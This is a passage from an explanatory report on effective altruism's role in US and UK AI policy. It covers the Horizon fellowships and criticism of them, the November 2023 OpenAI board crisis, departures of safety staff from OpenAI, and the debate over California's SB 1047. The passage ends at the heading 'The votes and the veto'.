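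Some of the British ties had little to do with effective altruism. The Citizens, a campaign group, pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) that two founders of DeepMind had invested in 2017 in Entrepreneur First, the company of Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit. Such investments are a familiar kind of conflict of interest between business and government. Christiano's case, by contrast, involved a small circle of people who advised, funded and housed one another, and who would have been hard to avoid when the field had few specialists.

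The US government made Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented the institute's hiring and RAND's work on the order as part of one pattern of effective altruist influence.

### The criticism from people working on present harms

Many of the network's first critics were researchers and campaigners concerned with the harm AI already does. They argued that Congress has time for only a few technology bills. If senators' advisers worry mainly about extinction, the senators may spend that time on hypothetical future models and neglect biased hiring software, the treatment of workers and the market power of the largest companies. Rules on those subjects would cost the companies money now. Licences for advanced AI might even help the leading labs, which can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals.

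Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, made this argument to Politico. He asked what evidence supported the predictions of catastrophe, and said that limits on who may do "risky" AI work would favour today's leading companies. Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic gave some reason for the suspicion. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

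Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would apply to companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and not to start-ups and independent researchers. That depends on how lawmakers draft the rules. Requiring all AI developers to hold a licence would protect the largest firms, while rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power would exempt nearly everyone else. Biden's order used such a threshold and required reports, not licences.

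Zwetsloot responded that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policy outcomes. Asked about fellows who came from AI companies, he said that some former employees are quite critical of the companies they left. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and burdensome regulation.

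The order also contained sections on workers, civil rights and competition, so the safety agenda had not displaced those subjects from the White House's most important AI policy. The effect on Congress is harder to judge, because by the end of 2024 it had passed neither a licensing scheme nor a general law on algorithmic bias, and nobody can say which bills senators would have taken up with different advisers.

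The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that these risks deserve attention but objects to making artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, the only concern. It argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. That may explain some of the funding, but it is not evidence for or against the risk itself.

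### The conservative criticism

Conservative writers used much of the same evidence to make a different charge. In its summary of Politico's first article, the Daily Caller News Foundation described a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation building a vast network to shape AI policy. The label had a basis, since Moskovitz had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Donald Trump.

The charge is most convincing when it concerns accountability. Voters and Congress control government partly by deciding how much it may spend on staff. A donor who offers free experts gets around that limit and influences which kinds of experts an office can choose from. Many fellows later take permanent government jobs, so the donor's influence can continue after the payments end.

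Cruz pressed this point in mid-2024 in letters to four agencies about staff paid by outside funders. The White House said that agencies had finished every task then due under the AI order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz suspected that they had relied on staff on loan under the 1970 act, whom agencies need not report to the government's central personnel office. His complaint about transparency was sound. His conclusion that large AI companies were directing policy from the inside had less support, because his main examples were personal donations by Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

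Conservative coverage picked up again in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found the clearest signs of the fellows' policy work in export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support as a way to limit China's AI programme. One fellow had worked on the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

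Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts decide what they do. The Washington Examiner itself counted nine congressional fellows placed in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had taken fellows too. These placements suggest that the donor wanted its concerns heard in both parties, and they are hard to reconcile with a plan to staff the government for the left. On chip controls, the donor's concerns matched what Republican national security hawks already believed.

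Similar questions arose about advisers who had never been Horizon fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while in the White House, had used the 1970 act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan went on to help design the chip controls, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep.

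But the documents also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### How older fellowships compare

Outside organisations paid for congressional advisers long before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and TechCongress, a non-profit, has placed technologists there since 2016. Congressional offices want more fellows than they can get. Open Philanthropy noted in 2021 that 100 offices competed for 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that TechCongress fellows received seven offers each in 2020.

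Companies with a direct interest in AI law have helped to pay for such advisers. In September 2023 the law firm Akin Gump reported in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* that AAAS had sent six AI specialists to the Senate. Two of them went to Heinrich and Rounds, who were also on Politico's list. Microsoft, Google and other AI companies supported that programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. These companies stood to gain or lose more directly from the Senate's decisions than Open Philanthropy did, so any objection to Horizon based on its donor's interests applies at least as strongly to this arrangement.

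The fellowships differed most in how they chose people. The organisers of Open Philanthropy's fellowship said in *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, that they expected their fellows to have much the same experience as those at AAAS and TechCongress. But they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies. The selection criteria in the call for applicants included "sufficient alignment" with Open Philanthropy's longtermist interests and priorities.

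Horizon has since said that it does not screen for ideology, and Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. The early documents suggest closer involvement. An Open Philanthropy programme officer was responsible for the fellowship, and fellows needed the funder's agreement to renew a placement. These documents cover only the rounds before Horizon took over, so they do not show how it chose later cohorts.

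Horizon has also funded the older programmes. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of Horizon's grant-making, lists $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

### Cruz and the British research centre

On 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the British research centre that Flynn had co-founded, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. GovAI's staff had lobbied officials in Washington, commented on proposed federal policies and spoken at a Senate AI forum. That week GovAI was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

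The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) described the letter as a request for a Justice Department investigation. In the letter, Cruz asked for registration records and correspondence to help his own investigation, and FedScoop reported it that way. GovAI said it was aware of the request. Garland left office two months later.

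Lobbying by a foreign organisation is a fair subject for scrutiny, but Cruz's legal argument had a gap. The act requires agents to register, not principals, yet Cruz called GovAI a principal and concluded that it should register. To show that GovAI was an agent, he needed evidence that it acted for someone else abroad, such as the British government. He cited research collaborations and the joint conference, but these do not prove that Britain controlled or paid for GovAI's work.

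Cruz also wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it counted unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. Critics on the left were accusing the same network of neglecting those subjects.

### The programme since 2025

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has kept growing under the Trump administration. It had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job notice with a February 2026 deadline. TechCongress's *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in its 2026 cohort. Rutgers University carried an advertisement for Horizon's 2027 round that offered salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and listed the White House and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) among past hosts.

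Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists 2024 gifts of $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts without being named in public records. Horizon says it has many donors of differing politics, and its early supporters included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation as well as Open Philanthropy. But the filings do not show how much it still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna.

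Supporters say government needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an appeal to donors, points out that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It also quotes Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* proposed in 2026 that Congress pay for its own experts so that it could rely less on industry briefings and fellows. Zwetsloot had told the Chronicle in 2023 that fellowships were no long-term solution and that government needed permanent expertise of its own.

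## The dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors responsible had ties to effective altruism. Within five days they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four were leaving the board. Many investors and founders concluded that effective altruists had tried to stop AI by wrecking its leading company. Later testimony suggests instead that the directors acted because they believed Altman was misleading them. By the time this testimony came out, much of the technology industry already saw the safety community as a threat.

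### Why a non-profit board could dismiss Altman

OpenAI was a non-profit that needed billions of dollars for computing, so in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise the money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) warned investors that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of directors could hold a stake in it.

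Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 without getting a seat on its board, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. Shareholders could not vote to reverse the directors' decisions.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were independent directors:

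- Helen Toner, a researcher at the Georgetown think tank CSET, had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. Toner joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky left the seat he had taken when Open Philanthropy made its grant.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures.
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had a much thinner connection. He sat on the board of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company.

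Sutskever led research on controlling superintelligent AI but was not known as an effective altruist. He, D'Angelo and Altman had all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so signing it is weak evidence of who wanted to remove Altman.

### From dismissal to return

The board's announcement said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. The company named Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, interim chief executive (OpenAI 2023). The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day.

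Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever gave this sworn testimony in October 2025 for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company.

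On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who was trying to get Altman reinstated, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear had publicly argued for slowing AI development, so his appointment seemed to confirm suspicions that Altman's dismissal was about safety. But Shear wrote on taking the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. He soon threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

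Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI group. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter in which they called on the board to resign and threatened to move to Microsoft, Good Morning America reported. Many of them were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

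Late on 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The following week, Altman and Taylor told staff in messages that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. The old directors had kept their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because the staff could leave together and Microsoft was ready to employ them.

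### Did effective altruists try to stop AI?

Toner did have ties to effective altruism and a quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and Altman discussed with Sutskever whether she should leave the board. People who already distrusted the movement took her remark about destroying the company as further evidence against it.

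Sutskever's role is hard to fit into that account. He testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That became true after several board members left in 2023. He then wrote a 52-page memo, at the independent directors' request, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

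Yet Sutskever was not an ally of Toner or Anthropic. He called Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported asking her to leave. In his memo, he complained that Altman had failed to reject demands from Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and later left to found Anthropic.

Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, who later helped bring Altman back. Her recorded testimony, played at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, supported the complaint about candour. She described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

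Toner told the same court that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had given an example two years earlier, saying that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). In his own testimony, Altman denied that he was dishonest.

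OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, and that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero.

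The review has limits as evidence. OpenAI did not release the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), and the committee in charge of the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman. The finding that the old board's criticism of Altman's candour was sincere is more convincing than the finding that OpenAI's products had not alarmed anyone, because only the second served OpenAI's interests.

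The board's concerns about trust and safety partly overlapped. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misled Murati about the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Directors who thought AI could be catastrophic had more reason than most to worry about a chief executive they could not trust. Still, the evidence so far is much stronger that the board dismissed Altman because it distrusted him than that it did so to slow AI down.

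The directors handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they had not investigated fully or let Altman respond to their concerns. It also found that they were entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had relied on Murati's word for many of his claims and had not checked them with the people involved.

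Sutskever said that on the weekend after the dismissal the board held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and said that practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Toner replied publicly that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". According to Marketing AI Institute, she also disputed that directors other than Sutskever had favoured a merger.

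Even if Sutskever's account is right, the merger talks with Anthropic began after the dismissal, so they are weak evidence of why it happened. OpenAI itself had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a competitive race. Suspicion of a plot persisted nonetheless, and at the deposition OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei and the Amodeis' positions at Anthropic.

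An advisory jury sided with OpenAI at the trial and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the trial did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss its chief executive.

### The accelerationists' explanation

Accelerationists had begun to describe AI safety as an enemy of progress well before the board dismissed Altman. Their online movement, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, appeared on Twitter in 2022, and its name parodied effective altruism. Its best-known account was the anonymous Based Beff Jezos. Forbes identified the account's owner in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google researcher who had founded a computing hardware company. Followers called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists.

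Marc Andreessen, a leading investor, backed these ideas. In a June 2023 essay, he compared the campaign for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" had helped "bootleggers" who profited from the ban. He cast people afraid of AI as the Baptists and company chiefs who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023, a month before the dismissal. Its section "The Enemy" describes the enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people. The list begins with "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, and also includes "sustainability", "social responsibility", the precautionary principle, "risk management" and "de-growth". Elsewhere the manifesto calls preventing an AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder".

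Most of that list has nothing to do with effective altruism. It groups people worried about superintelligence with environmentalists, corporate ethics officers and content moderators, whom Silicon Valley's right associated with the political left. Many effective altruists would have been surprised to be placed among these groups, since the movement's favourite causes include economic growth in poor countries. The grouping made it easier to treat a dispute about one technology as part of a wider political conflict.

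Altman's dismissal in November then seemed to show what the "decels" would do with power. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". Roberts (2023), who quoted the remark in Fortune a year after FTX's collapse, expected the dismissal to make effective altruism "even less popular than it is already". Vinod Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in an article for The Information.

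Armstrong made the charge conditionally, but people who repeated it often dropped the condition. Whatever the directors' motives, investors also had a grievance, because a board that owed them nothing had put their money at risk without warning. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure. Andreessen later became one of the largest funders of election campaigns against AI regulation.

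OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the company and can replace the company's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. So the legal power that the board used in 2023 still exists, but of the six directors who held it then, only Altman and D'Angelo remain.

### Safety staff leave OpenAI

The dispute over Altman's leadership continued inside the company. In July 2023 OpenAI had created a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

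Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, so his departure is not good evidence of a protest over safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as AI grew more capable. Vox then reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

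In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo and ten others from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the companies to stop punishing criticism and to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators. Toner and William Saunders, a former member of the superalignment team, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October to work on policy outside the company.

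These critics changed the argument in Washington, where opponents had dismissed AI safety advocates as philosophers and donors with no experience of building the technology. Kokotajlo and Saunders had worked at OpenAI, the leading company, and had given up well-paid jobs there. Their background made it much harder to accuse advocates of ignorance or of seeking profit for OpenAI, though it does not make their forecasts right.

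In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a member of the safety community, to its board and its safety committee. He was a former OpenAI researcher who had later worked for the government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, and that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining.

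### Avoiding the effective altruist label

FTX's collapse had already made the name "effective altruism" a liability. The OpenAI crisis gave people who worked on AI another reason to avoid it, and many described themselves as working on "AI safety" instead. Effective altruists disagreed about how much responsibility they bore for the board's actions. Some thought those actions reflected directly on the movement because Open Philanthropy had once held a seat on the board. Others objected to laments that "EAs" had lost their seats, because these implied that only members of the movement could be trusted to care about safety.

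Anthropic's leaders also distanced themselves from effective altruism. Asked about it by Wired in March 2025, Daniela Amodei said, "I don't identify with that terminology", and called the term outdated. But her husband, Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that January. Her brother Dario had been an early signatory of the pledge from Giving What We Can, an effective altruist group, to donate at least a tenth of one's income.

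Some effective altruists accused the company of not being fully honest about these connections. In the company's defence, a person can share some of a movement's ideas without belonging to it, and Anthropic answers to investors and customers who have no interest in effective altruism. But Amodei's answer left out ties that anyone could look up, and opponents could present the omission as concealment. They continued to call Anthropic an effective altruist company regardless of how its leaders described themselves.

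## State AI safety bills in California and New York, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 AI safety groups helped introduce SB 1047, a California bill that would have penalised AI developers whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Most of the industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Both laws require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. While California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed one of the bill's advocates for his communications about it.

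### Who was behind SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. It had three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that promote a bill and often help write it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Another was Encode Justice, now called Encode, which began as a youth campaign about AI and civil rights. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on poverty and corporate power and came from the economic left rather than from effective altruism.

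In *Lies and deception*, an article defending the bill, Lovely writes that Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher and director of the Center for AI Safety, advised on the bill's text. Critics pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and might have benefited from mandatory audits. He said in July 2024 that he would give up his shares.

### What the bill required

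The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was about ten times what any model had used at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, such a model took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

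The bill addressed "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as comparable threats to public safety. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

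Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, and to publish a redacted version.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check its compliance every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement for the state attorney general, and the developer had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. It could not retaliate against employees who reported dangers to the state.

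Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask for damages, or for a court order before any harm had occurred. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol and how closely the developer had followed it.

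### The campaign against the bill

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, led the opposition. It set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives (Transformer, *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). It also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely. Y Combinator, which invests in and trains start-ups, organised a letter from founders. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Fortune (2024) that summer.

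Andreessen Horowitz had a direct interest in the outcome, since its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener, the firm argued that the bill would help "big tech" at the expense of new competitors, because large companies have many lawyers to handle certificates and audits, while start-ups would have to pay expensive outside counsel (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). But most of the companies that the firm said would benefit opposed the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with objections, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Technology trade associations also opposed it.

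OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August 2024, in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His reply was fair, because the letter was almost entirely about who should regulate. The weakness in OpenAI's position was that Congress had passed no federal equivalent and showed little sign of doing so.

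Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Eight Democrats in California's congressional delegation, among them Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August to oppose the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still asked the Assembly to reject it. They thought the science of testing AI systems was too immature to support a restrictive law, and that controlling laboratory equipment and materials was a better way to stop people making weapons. They also wanted lawmakers to deal with misuse that was already happening, such as scams and fake pornography.

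Researchers who study AI's present harms had made a similar criticism of the fellowship programme in Washington. Lofgren and Eshoo also worried that if only a few companies had to comply, those companies might capture the regulator.

### Anthropic's demands and the August amendments

In July, Anthropic told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written, although the bill's safety protocols resembled its own policies. Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a company for large penalties when no harm had occurred, and that officials would be setting standards in a field where nobody yet knew what worked. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product.

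Anthropic proposed letting each company decide what went into its safety plan. The state would punish companies that failed to publish a plan or lied about it. If a catastrophe occurred, a company whose plan had fallen short of good practice would share the liability. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal. It argued that an AI developer, unlike the maker of a laptop used by a terrorist, can train its product to refuse to help.

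Wiener accepted many of these suggestions in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes. The amendments limited penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and dropped plans for a new regulatory agency, the Frontier Model Division. A separate supervisory board stayed in the bill and grew from five members to nine. Developers no longer had to sign their statements under penalty of perjury. They had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

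Wiener did not accept every proposed change. The bill still required cloud computing companies to check the identity of their largest customers, and it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days.

On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic (2024) was not certain of this, and warned that the attorney general's power to seek court orders could still lead to overreach. The company never formally endorsed the bill. Supporters could fairly complain that Anthropic had helped to weaken the text and then given it only lukewarm approval, but the letter was still useful to them because a company that would have to obey the law had said compliance was feasible.

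### The supporters

The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to the bill, wrote in late August that California should probably pass it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and more than 100 film and television figures, including Mark Ruffalo and Jane Fonda, urged Newsom to sign it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged him to sign. OpenAI had told its staff they were free to sign such a petition.

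Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump when he supported the bill, while Pelosi and Khanna sided with Andreessen Horowitz against it, so the dispute was not one between the left and the technology industry. Many of the largest AI companies also objected to the bill, which makes it hard to explain as a simple case of regulatory capture.

### Disputed claims about the bill

Y Combinator's letter contained the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, correctly called this "categorically false". Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to forecasts about uncertain dangers, and that fear of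 prosecution might lead them to list every conceivable risk. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, after which neither argument applied.

Opponents also said that the bill would burden start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that many young AI companies had raised more than $100 million, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, not to a company's funding. The bill's duties fell on developers, a term that excluded people who made small changes to a model, although the firm claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Its objection about fine-tuning was stronger, because the July text set a computing threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. The August amendments added a minimum cost.

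The dispute over open models was harder to settle. Developers of open models publish their parameters so that anyone can download and alter them. Critics said the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch", would make publishing them impossible. But the requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, and Wiener had amended the bill to make that explicit.

The restriction on releasing dangerous models was a more serious problem for them. A developer had to consider what others might do by cheaply fine-tuning its model, which it could not control once it had published the parameters. The Assembly committee's analysts estimated that a model's behaviour can begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion. The bill made the original developer responsible for derivatives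 even when others had fine-tuned them using nearly a third as much computation as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the analysts wrote, though they supported the bill. The amended text limited the developer's responsibility to harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. SB 1047 would have made it legally risky to publish a very capable open model, though it would not have banned open models.

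Two other objections contradicted each other. Y Combinator said the bill would not apply to companies outside California, which would give developers a reason to leave. Andreessen Horowitz said it would apply to developers with no connection to California, which might make it unconstitutional. Wiener said it covered any developer doing business in the state, as California's privacy law does.

The House Democrats wrote that the bill required companies to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July. The final text required developers only to "consider" it.

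Lovely traced how such claims spread. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated the kill switch argument in Fortune without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Pelosi then cited Li and the House Democrats, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House Democrats.

Wiener, too, made a misleading claim when he told the investors in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Anthropic read the bill as allowing large penalties even if no harm occurred. Wiener narrowed the penalties in August, which suggests that Anthropic was right.

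### The votes and the veto

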